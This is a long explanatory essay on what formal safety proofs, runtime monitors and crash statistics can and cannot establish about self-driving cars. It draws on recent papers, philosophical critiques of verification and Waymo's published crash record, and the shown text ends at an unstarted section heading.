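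Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot representing an aircraft on a taxiway, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. At a higher confidence level, the robot was less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but the sets were larger, so it got stuck more often. The abstract describes the result as local safety, but the paper leaves the proof to future work. The proof is difficult because the calibration data, as they describe it, comes from a robot that chooses its actions at random. A shielded robot visits different places, so the sets may contain the true state less often than the confidence level implies.

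*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested this shield on a similar taxiing task, with 200 simulated 20-step runs at each setting. At the setting with the fewest failures, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck, so only 2% finished. At the setting with the most completed runs, 25% finished and about three quarters failed.

Their alternative combines the current observation with earlier ones. Suppose earlier images suggest that the object at the kerb is a pushchair with a probability between 40% and 60%. The network now labels it as a pushchair, which it does for 70% to 90% of pushchairs and for 20% to 40% of bins. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is lowest if every figure is as unfavourable to a pushchair as possible:

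0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

It is 87% with the most favourable figures. The shield allows an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe at every probability in this range. The method uses a separate error rate for each true state. These rates don't depend on how often the vehicle visits that state, so they remain valid when the controller changes, though a change in the weather can invalidate them.

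In the same comparison, this shield reduced the share of stuck runs to 46%, but 32% of the runs failed. Its guarantee also weakens quickly. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability that 20 steps in a row are safe is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a system that makes ten decisions per second takes 20 steps in two seconds.

The poor results are partly due to inaccurate perception. In another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the observations almost always identified the true state, and every shield tested completed about 97% to 99% of the runs at its best setting. When perception is unreliable, a shield can make a vehicle more cautious but can't supply the missing information.

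### Is the car still in its operational design domain?

A proof that assumes an operational design domain (ODD) applies only while the car is inside that domain, so the car also has to monitor the conditions around it. The standard ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD and groups the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), the environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). This vocabulary helps people understand each other's descriptions, but software needs exact conditions that it can evaluate.

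*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD and a description of the current conditions from YAML, a human-readable structured text format, into formulas for the solver Z3. If Z3 finds that no values satisfy all the formulas together, the current conditions are outside the ODD.

Take a car designed for urban streets with a speed limit of at most 50 km/h and rainfall of at most 2.5 millimetres per hour. In logic, its ODD is:

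road = urban ∧ limit ≤ 50 ∧ rain ≤ 2.5

The solver gives these answers for an urban street with a limit of 50 km/h:

| Reported rainfall (mm/h) | Can all the formulas be true? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Inside the ODD |
| 4 | No | Outside the ODD |
| No value | Yes | Inside the ODD, perhaps wrongly |

The last row shows how missing data can make the check unreliable. If the rain sensor fails and the description leaves out the rainfall, the solver may assign it any value that makes the formulas true, such as zero. Engineers can avoid this by checking whether the reported conditions could also lie outside the ODD. Without a rainfall value they could, so the car should not assume that it is inside.

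The solver can also find contradictions in the ODD itself. Suppose the company adapts the car for motorways and changes the road type but forgets to change the speed limit. If the engineers have also told the solver that motorways have limits of at least 80 km/h, the formulas become:

road = motorway ∧ limit ≤ 50 ∧ (road = motorway → limit ≥ 80)

No road satisfies all three, so this ODD is empty. A proof that the car is safe throughout such an ODD would be vacuous.

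Contradictions are harder to find if they affect only part of an ODD. If the first condition were "urban or motorway", the solver would report no problem because urban streets would still satisfy the formulas, even though the car could never use its motorway functions. An engineer would have to check the motorway part separately. Rafie and colleagues let users do this by selecting individual modules of an ODD.

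The paper's example is a parking assistant that requires a curved parking space longer than 12 metres. It excludes spaces that are on the hard shoulder or partly in the car's lane if the surface is snow-covered or has puddles. For a snow-covered space on the shoulder, the solver correctly reports that the conditions are outside the ODD. The researchers also checked the translation with 145 test cases, which are good evidence that it works but don't prove it correct for every ODD. They ran the tool on up to 5,000 sets of current conditions, with an ODD of up to 1,000 variables, and the running time increased roughly in proportion to the number of sets.

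### Water that looks like wet asphalt

The check is meant to reveal when the car's perception can't be trusted, but the solver's input is the conditions that the car has perceived. Suppose the ODD permits wet asphalt but excludes standing water, and the camera software mistakes a flooded dip in the road for wet asphalt. The solver correctly deduces from this false input that the car is inside its ODD, and the car drives into the water at full speed.

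Engineers can reduce this dependence by measuring conditions in other ways. A map can supply the road type, and a rain sensor can detect rain without interpreting an image. The sun's angle, which mattered so much to the automated landing system, can be calculated from the time, the date and the vehicle's position. But an independent measurement may describe something slightly different from what matters. A rain sensor detects water falling on the windscreen, so it would miss the flooded dip if the storm had ended an hour earlier. Wheel slip would reveal the loss of grip more reliably, but only once the car was in the water.

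### Scenes that nobody listed

Many unusual scenes, such as the earlier example of two people carrying a mattress, are inside the ODD but may be unlike anything in the perception network's training data. Researchers therefore build out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much an image, or the network's response to it, differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car treats the network's output as unreliable.

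No useful detector can catch every possible unfamiliar scene. It has to accept most familiar images, and any unfamiliar scene that produces an accepted image will pass. If a flooded dip and wet asphalt produce the same pixels, no program can distinguish them from the image alone, however much data its developers have. A guarantee needs an assumption about how unfamiliar scenes differ from familiar ones, and people would have to make that assumption about scenes they haven't thought of.

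False alarms limit these detectors too. Suppose a detector examines ten images per second, wrongly rejects 1% of the familiar ones and catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. It would produce about 360 false alarms per hour. If one image in 100,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many isolated false alarms, but it would delay the car's response and would not remove false alarms with a lasting cause, such as low sun.

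An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily one the network gets wrong. A network may recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume and overlook one in ordinary clothes. The Apollo study shows how easily the two are confused. Its camera and lidar programs each have a fault called "out-of-distribution sample", but Antonante and colleagues recorded this fault whenever the program's output was wrong, regardless of how unusual the input was. Their best method for single moments identified faults in the programs with 83% accuracy, compared with about 97% for faults in the outputs. Recording faults this way is sensible for measuring errors that affect driving, but the results don't show how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar scenes.

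### Stopping can be dangerous

If a monitor raises an alarm and the car can't continue its journey safely, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, a planned way of reaching a stable state with as little risk as possible. The car might stop in its lane, pull over on the hard shoulder or continue slowly to the next exit. Some systems first prompt a human driver to take over, but Jackson and colleagues point out that people become less attentive when they only supervise.

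Stopping in the lane is the simplest option because it requires little information about the car's surroundings. It is usually a good choice on a quiet residential street, but it can cause a crash on a foggy motorway. Suppose a lorry is following at 90 km/h and its driver can see 60 metres ahead. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry hits the stationary car at about 60 km/h. A stopped car can also block a level crossing or the path of an ambulance.

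Pulling over avoids some of these dangers but requires more perception, because the car has to find the hard shoulder and check that nobody is standing on it, just when a monitor has signalled that perception may be wrong. The car may also have misidentified the reason for stopping, as in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road while pulling over. A monitor that identifies the faulty component is therefore more useful than one that only raises a general alarm. If only the camera has failed, the car might still use lidar to check that the shoulder is free.

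This also affects how to read the results for shields, which can run out of permitted actions and leave the vehicle stuck. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck vehicle could take another reading, go straight on, stop or call a human operator, but they do not study which it should choose. A car can be stuck in this sense while travelling at 50 km/h, so someone still has to show that the fallback is safe from the car's position and speed at that moment.

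The fallback also takes time. If the next motorway exit is three kilometres away, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs more than two minutes to reach it, and light rain can turn into a downpour by then. If the car starts to leave the motorway only when rainfall reaches the limit of its safety proof, it may complete the manoeuvre in conditions the proof doesn't cover. Engineers therefore have to set the trigger lower, or prove that the car can drive safely for a few more minutes in heavier rain.

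## What does a finished proof establish?

Runtime monitors can check some of the conditions that a safety proof relies on, but only if engineers have written those conditions down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe how such conditions connect a proof to a real system. The proof is about a model *m* and the data *x* that engineers used to build it, such as calibration recordings. The claim that matters to passengers is about the real car *w* in the actual conditions *e*. Assumptions join the two:

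(*m* and *x* have the proved property) ∧ (*w*, *e*, *m* and *x* meet the assumptions) ⇒ (*w* has the promised property in *e*)

A theorem prover can establish the first part. The second part is a factual claim that engineers have to support with measurements and inspections. If it is false, the car may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

### The assumptions behind one lane-keeping claim

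The lane and the car in the Western Michigan steering study leave 0.668 metres on each side. Suppose that software estimates the car's distance from the lane's centre once a second, and steers so as to remove half of the estimated distance by the next estimate. The estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, and wind and the slope of the road never push the car sideways by more than 0.1 metres per second. If the car is now at most 0.5 metres from the centre, its distance one second later is at most

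0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 metres

The first term is the half of the car's true distance from the centre that remains, the second is the share of the estimation error that enters the steering, and the third is the push from wind and slope. The same calculation holds for every later second, so the car always stays within 0.5 metres of the centre and therefore in its lane.

This is a complete proof about the model. Li and colleagues sort assumptions into 14 kinds, which work well as a checklist for what the real car needs:

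| Kind of assumption | What this claim needs | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Physical dynamics | The tyres grip the road | Ice |
| Environment and other agents | Wind and slope push the car by at most 0.1 m per second | A gust on a bridge |
| Human behaviour | Nobody in the car turns the wheel | A nervous driver grabs it |
| System abstraction | The car strays no further between estimates than it does at them | It swings out and back within a second |
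| Model validity | The formula describes the real controller and car on every bend | A bend tighter than any the engineers considered |
| Starting state | The car starts within 0.5 m of the centre | The driver switches the system on near the edge |
| Actuation | The steering can move the car 0.4 m sideways in a second | A weak steering motor |
| Sensing | The camera is clean, aligned and up to date | A knock in a car park |
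| Perception | The estimate is within 0.3 m of the true distance | Old lane markings at roadworks |
| Timing | The software finishes every cycle on time | An overloaded computer |
| Neural regularity | The error also stays within 0.3 m between the positions that engineers tested | A sudden jump in the network's output |
| Neural architecture | The car runs the network that engineers measured | A software update |
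| Faults and tampering | No part fails and nobody interferes | Someone paints a false line |
| Tools and prior data | The reference positions used to measure the error were correct | A badly calibrated GPS receiver |

The table still leaves out at least one assumption the proof depends on, which is that the lane is 3.5 metres wide. If roadworks narrow it to 3 metres, the car has only 0.418 metres on each side. Engineers can use a checklist to recall kinds of assumption, but it can't show that they have found them all.

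The same arithmetic shows how much the guarantee depends on perception. If the estimate could be wrong by 0.5 metres, the car could drift up to 0.7 metres from the centre and leave the lane. The argument holds only for errors up to about 0.47 metres. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers publish such a sensitivity analysis with every guarantee that depends on sensors.

### What researchers leave unstated

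They make this recommendation because few researchers state such assumptions. The team collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring, published between 2014 and 2024. They labelled each assumption by kind, sometimes with more than one label, which gave 637 labels in total. Of these, 53.8% concerned the model, for instance its mathematical form, and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception.

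Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. But assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout. Most papers whose systems contained a network treated it as an ordinary part of the model, such as a smooth function.

A sensing assumption can be stated precisely. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that assumes at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. This assumption rules out long runs of missing measurements, which a limit on the average error rate doesn't.

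They also want authors to separate two sources of chance. Engineers who collected new data might measure a different error limit, and even with a fixed limit, some drives go worse than others. A guarantee would then have the form

Pr(data) [ Pr(drive) [ the car stays in its lane ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

A guarantee with α = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 means that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, in at least 99% of the repetitions the car would stay in its lane on at least 99.9% of drives.

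The survey probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Its search favoured papers with explicit guarantees, so it may under-represent work on perception, and some authors may have left out assumptions to meet a page limit. The survey may also have put assumptions under the broad label for model structure that belonged elsewhere. The figures describe what researchers write down, and a carmaker may check much more.

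### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Those assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the warning system's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

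Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that a program is connected to the world only through a model. Engineers write both the program and its specification in the model's terms, and the proof shows that the two are compatible, but not whether the model fits the world. Smith therefore wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He added that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world, or even agreed on what such a theory would look like.

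Smith gave traffic lights as one example. Many detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and bicycles often contain too little to trigger the change. He also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the other road's light turned green, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles.

Smith describes a second problem. Even if the model is accurate, a program can meet its specification without doing what the author wanted. For example, if a specification asks for two numbers whose product is a given number, a program that receives 14 can return 1 and 14, although the author wanted 2 and 7. The lane-keeping claim has the same weakness, because a parked car meets it.

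In Smith's view, simulation doesn't solve the first problem, because a simulator is also built from a model. Researchers have tested most perception contracts and runtime monitors in simulators. These tests are useful because they run real perception code on images that the proof's model doesn't contain, but they can't show how the code would respond to something the simulator's developers left out, such as a moonrise.

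The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in 1988 and started an acrimonious debate among computer scientists. A program can describe an abstract machine, which does what its definition says, or cause a physical machine to do something. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) quotes Fetzer as conceding that there are "no special difficulties" as long as the machine is abstract. For a physical processor, we also need evidence from experience that its circuits behave as the definition requires.

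Logic alone proves that every car either stays in its lane or doesn't, so the claim that nobody can prove anything about a physical system is, taken literally, too strong. But a useful specification has to rule out some possible behavior, and whether a real car meets it depends on physical facts as well as logic.

People who work in verification largely accept this. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) describes verification as a relationship between a model of the device and a model of the designers' intentions. The developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4 warn that their assumptions must hold and that users may expect things the proofs don't cover. They reply that a proof can still show the absence of bugs, which testing can't do. *Computational Logic* (2017) adds that no model can contain every detail, but that it should contain the aspects engineers worry about most. Engineers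 can then check the model separately, by methods ranging from professional judgement to systematic testing.

Smith himself recommended proofs as a way of finding errors, because attempting one forces people to make their model explicit. He thought that a proof could at best supplement real-life experience. But experience has a similar limitation, since a million kilometres without leaving the lane are reassuring only if future roads resemble past ones, and a test record doesn't list the ways they must be similar. A proof settles doubts about the reasoning but not about the assumptions, which engineers can examine one by one.

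How much a finished proof helps depends on what causes accidents. The blogger egdaylight quotes a 2020 column in which Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. The Tempe crash partly fits her description, because the design of Uber's software didn't consider jaywalkers.

### Does correct behaviour amount to understanding?

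If a proof's assumptions all hold and it covers every scene in the car's operational design domain (ODD), it shows that the car responds correctly to all of those scenes. On a functional view of understanding, the car therefore understands them, because understanding a scene is nothing more than responding to it correctly.

Even on this view, it matters which responses the proof covers. A car could stay in its lane for years without distinguishing a pushchair from a litter bin. The proof shows that the car knows what is present, how things relate, what may happen next and which rules apply only if the specification includes situations where a mistake about any of these would change the car's response. For example, the specification could require the car to give way to the pushchair but drive on past the bin.

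A more serious objection comes from shortcut learning, in which a network produces the right output from the wrong cue. Suppose a network meant to follow the lane markings has instead learned to keep three metres from the guard rail. On every road in its training data, the rail runs three metres from the lane's centre, so both rules give the same steering. If a proof covers every image a camera could capture on such roads, the network is exactly as safe there as one that follows the markings.

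At an emergency bay, the rail curves outwards until it is four metres from the lane's centre. The network follows the rail and steers the car a metre sideways, more than the 0.668 metres available. A network that follows the markings drives straight on. Whether a network follows the rail or the markings therefore makes a difference only in cases that the proof doesn't cover.

The boundary between the two can be hard to see. If the engineers wrote the ODD as "motorways in daylight", the emergency bay is inside the ODD, but the proof doesn't cover it. They wouldn't have listed the distance to the guard rail as an assumption, because they didn't know that the network used it. They wouldn't need to list it for a network that follows the markings. The cue a network uses determines which assumptions its proof has to include, so even someone who fully accepts the functional view has a practical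 reason to find out what the network responds to.

Engineers can rule out a shortcut they suspect, such as relying on the rail to steer. They can require correct steering for every distance to the rail between one and ten metres, and for roads with no rail. A successful proof would exclude the shortcut without anyone looking inside the network. But the network might instead rely on the dark strip that tyres leave on the asphalt, and the engineers would have to think of that separately. Methods that link a network's internal numbers to words, like the one Mangal and colleagues tested on an image classifier, might suggest other shortcuts to check, if the link is accurate.

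If a domain were small enough, a lookup table could list the correct response to every possible image. On the functional view, the table would understand the domain as well as anything could. Many people would reject this, because the table has no grasp of why any response is correct. The dispute doesn't matter for safety within the domain, but it matters outside it, because a competent driver can usually respond to images that aren't in the table.

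A complete proof can substitute for understanding in the cases it covers, but a car on a city street will also encounter cases it doesn't cover.

### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

Some researchers want to make proofs central to AI safety in general. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (Manheim, 2024) uses self-driving cars as a test case for this approach.

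Manheim would build the system from the bottom up, starting with a verified kernel. Engineers would then measure how often the sensors fail and use redundancy to keep that rate low. Finally, simple verified code would restrict the driving network to actions that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) permits. This would bound the probability that the car causes an accident, but other people could still crash into it.

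One commenter on the post objected that RSS is an extremely simplified toy world, and that a car can crash on a slippery road or misread the road's layout even if its sensors work perfectly. Manheim replied that ordinary engineering analysis already deals with grip and braking. He did correct his claim that rule-following cars would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong, limiting it to accidents the cars cause.

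Another commenter doubted that verified code could usefully restrict a driving network, because either it would forbid so much that the car couldn't drive well, or nobody could prove the permitted actions safe. Manheim thinks that following the rules mostly means limiting speed, which is easy to check. The experiments support each view in different circumstances. With an accurate list of road users, the Munich group's software filtered out unsafe paths without reducing driving performance. When perception was unreliable, shields often left a simulated vehicle with no permitted action.

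The computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised the hardest problem, which is that perception can fail in situations unlike anything in the data, and no measured failure rate covers those. Failure rates work well for brakes and engines because engineers know their faults. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", he concluded, because the car would need a perfect estimate of its own ignorance. He suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved under stated assumptions, and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim liked the phrase and added "Modulo Assumptions" to his title.

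Manheim agrees with Dietterich about open worlds but thinks that the narrower goal of not causing accidents is still achievable. This is not convincing for perception, because the narrower goal does not cover accidents caused by other people's recklessness but does cover those caused by the car's own perception errors. If a car fails to recognise a person on a zebra crossing and hits her, the car has caused the accident by any reasonable standard, including that of RSS.

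"Cause" is also less clear than the proof requires. A third commenter asked who is at fault if a car slides on oil. It could be a saboteur who poured the oil or a driver whose lorry tipped over, and if the road is icy, perhaps the city should have salted it. RSS settles such questions by defining reasonable behaviour, but a court might define it differently.

A safety proof doesn't need a complete model of the physical world, though critics are right that the world is too complicated for one. The lane-keeping proof assumes a limit on how far wind can push the car instead of modeling the wind itself. Reachability analysis assumes similar limits on how other drivers can move. Cautious limits like these work for distances, speeds and forces but not for kinds of objects, so the critics' argument is much stronger for perception than for braking.

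### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

Until recently, many program proofs took too much work to attempt. The proof of the seL4 kernel took experts many person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this. A language model can make up steps in a formal proof, but this does little harm because a small, reliable checking program rejects every invalid step and the model tries again.

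The results from 2026 largely support his view. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind a popular proof assistant, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety check in the programming language Move. With help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, he needed 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

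According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover only particular entry points to the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. They show that the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory. That requirement is the same for almost any program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for.

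Other successes also began with a clear statement of what to prove. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* derives the specification from a published standard. Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and a mathematician told TechRadar that it makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". No proof about a car could match that description, because even the simple lane-keeping claim needs at least 15 assumptions about the world.

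In one experiment, an AI model found far more bugs when it was given a specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave a Claude model the source code of programs with 21 known bugs and asked it to argue informally that the code was correct. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the intended rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The sample is small, and the arguments were not formal proofs.

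A verified version of the compression program zlib illustrates both of Smith's problems. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing it with many automatically generated inputs, which revealed a memory error. As jmason (2026) explains, the error was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct. A second bug, which let an attacker disable the program, was in a part that had no specification. Otherwise the program held up very well.

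Language models can also write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that study a program, decide what it should do and prove theorems about it. On three projects, they produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Someone still has to judge whether such specifications express the right requirement. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses a panel of language models for this and describes their verdicts as "evidence rather than proof".

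For a self-driving car, this help is likely to be greatest after perception has produced its list of objects. Agents could translate more traffic rules into logic, search for contradictions between them, and repeat the proofs whenever developers change the planner. To make up for the missing definition of a pedestrian in pixels, engineers could let a large vision model decide which images show one, but a proof would then establish only that the car's network agrees with another network, which may have learned the same shortcuts. A language model also cannot deduce that a camera's estimate is always within 0.3 metres of the truth, because someone has to measure the error on the road.

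## How does a proof in a bounded domain relate to safety on real roads?

Suppose a carmaker has a correct safety proof that covers its car's whole operational design domain (ODD). People can still get hurt in three ways:

- **The car meets its specification and every assumption holds.** For example, another driver runs into the back of the car at a red light. A proof based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the car won't cause a crash.
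- **An assumption fails inside the ODD.** The camera software misses a cyclist on a dry street in daylight, although the proof relies on it to detect her.
- **The car leaves its ODD.** Rain turns to snow before the car can park.

The proof removes only a different kind of harm, in which the car breaks its specification although every assumption holds. Let *H* be a harmful crash in a given mile, *D* the event that the car is inside its ODD, *A* that all the assumptions hold and *S* that the car meets its specification. The total risk is

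P(*H*) = P(*H*, *D*, *A*, *S*) + P(*H*, *D*, *A*, not *S*) + P(*H*, *D*, not *A*) + P(*H*, not *D*)

and a perfect proof makes P(*H*, *D*, *A*, not *S*) zero. The table illustrates this with invented numbers of injury crashes per 100 million miles:

| Circumstances of the crash | No proof | Perfect proof | Perfect proof and better perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, car breaks its specification | 30 | 0 | 0 |
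| Assumptions hold, car meets its specification | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An assumption fails inside the ODD | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Car is outside its ODD | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 40 |

In this example, an assumption fails once every 100,000 miles, or 1,000 times in 100 million miles, and 4% of these failures lead to a crash that injures someone. That makes 40 crashes, more than half of the 70 that remain after the proof. In the last column, an assumption fails once every 400,000 miles, which prevents another 30 crashes, as many as the proof did. To get real numbers, a company would have to record every failed assumption, including the many that do no harm.

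Engineers can shift risk from one source to another. If they exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain (ODD), the proof no longer has to cover it, but the car may still encounter it. If they assume less about other drivers, the assumptions fail less often, but the car has to drive more cautiously, and more drivers may rear-end it.

An ODD can also leave out the hardest parts of a road. In the steering study at Western Michigan University, Ghalan and colleagues had a conventional controller drive through both intersections on the arterial road and excluded them from every measurement. They also left out rain, because the simulator draws it partly at random and their method of blending two images can't represent that randomness. These limits are sensible for a first experiment, but a taxi on that road would have to cross the intersections, sometimes in the rain.

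### From the simulator to the test track

How much we can learn about safety from a simulated test depends on how well its results carry over to a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured this at a test site in Concord, California. They built a detailed copy of the site in a simulator and ran Baidu's Apollo software both in the simulator and in a real Lincoln.

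The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The researchers described this scene in Scenic, a programming language in which one short program can represent a whole range of situations. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. The requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart:

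□ ( distance > 2.5 )

Software simulated 1,294 variants, and about 2% of them broke the requirement. This was a search for failures rather than a proof, but the logical formula let software check every run against the same standard.

The team then repeated seven variants on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. Of the eight runs of variants that had been unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of variants that had been safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe on the track. In the other run, the distance fell to 1.94 metres, compared with a minimum of 5.85 metres in the simulator.

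These samples are small, and all the runs involved one scene at one intersection. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 24% to 91% for the unsafe variants and 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones. The simulator was useful for choosing tests, because variants picked at random would rarely have been unsafe. But one failure in 15 supposedly safe runs is far too many for a guarantee.

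A guarantee can carry over from a simulator to a track if the car's journeys in the two are close enough. Fremont and colleagues measured closeness with the Skorokhod distance, which matches up the moments of two journeys and takes the largest remaining difference in position or timing. The real journeys differed from simulations of the same runs by 5 to 11 metres or seconds on average. If the car could be 5 metres from its simulated position, it would have to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian in the simulator to guarantee 2.5 metres on the track. None of the seven variants left that much room. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

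They also replayed the recordings to find out why six track runs were unsafe. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. A detector that never missed a pedestrian would therefore have addressed only one of the six failures, while a proof about the planner might have exposed four.

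### How many miles would be enough?

Another way to assess a car is to drive it on public roads and count crashes. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5% once *rn* exceeds about 3. A company therefore needs about 3/*r* miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below *r*.

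Kalra and Paddock applied this to traffic deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. At the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles without a death. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the US government's early estimate for 2024, it is 250 million miles.

The distance is longer if the car has some fatal crashes. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where a car would need to drive about 6.62 billion kilometres to demonstrate an improvement. Average drivers could expect ten fatal accidents over that distance. A car with four would be significantly better, because average drivers would have four or fewer by luck only about 3% of the time.

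These calculations also assume that the car stays the same, but strictly speaking, every software update creates a new car that has driven no miles. Even when companies can argue that an update changed only one component, that change can affect how the others behave.

A proof can shorten the test driving needed to show that a car is safe, because engineers can count failures of the proof's assumptions instead of deaths. Suppose a proof shows that the car never causes a fatal crash while a certain detection assumption holds. If engineers establish that the assumption fails less than once per million miles, and that at most one failure in a thousand is fatal, then the car causes less than one death per billion miles. Showing that the assumption fails this rarely takes 3 million miles without a failure, compared with 3 billion miles without a death to show the same death rate directly.

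This advantage depends on noticing every failure, including those that do no harm, so the company needs a record of the actual scene for all 3 million miles. It also needs evidence for the figure of one in a thousand. The company won't count failures of any unlisted assumption that the proof relies on.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes a detailed crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

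| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% rarer than for human drivers, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% rarer. The figures are now 93% and 96% with almost five times the mileage, and this stability makes luck an unlikely explanation.

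The comparison still depends on several choices, including how to adjust for unreported human crashes. Waymo must report even minor contact to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, but human drivers often don't report crashes. Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

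Comparisons of crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo compares its crash rate with the rate for crashed vehicles, which is appropriate because usually only one of the vehicles in a crash belongs to its fleet.

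The human figures come from the counties where Waymo operates and are weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. They exclude freeways and don't account for the time of day. They also include drunk and distracted drivers. An average of all drivers is a fair baseline for Waymo's stated aim of measuring the effect on existing traffic, but it would be misleading to conclude that the car is 82% safer than a sober, attentive person.

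According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A record from those roads, like a proof, is therefore limited to a particular domain, and neither shows how the cars would perform on a snowy village street.

The record provides much less evidence about individual cities and rare events. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and lists a 100% reduction for both. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence of an improvement. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, with roughly a 15% chance of having none. Across all five areas, Waymo had only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, too few to estimate its death rate reliably.

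Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's total. Waymo had 88 of these, compared with 169 for human drivers. Some would have happened even if the car had met a perfect RSS specification, because the count includes crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

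Crash records include the effects of failed assumptions that no engineer has thought of, in proportion to how often they cause harm, which proofs can't provide. Unlike fleet data, a proof can cover a situation before anyone has encountered it and identify the conditions on which safety depends. Fleet data may also miss a car's serious misunderstanding of traffic if nobody gets hurt.

### Stopping for a school bus

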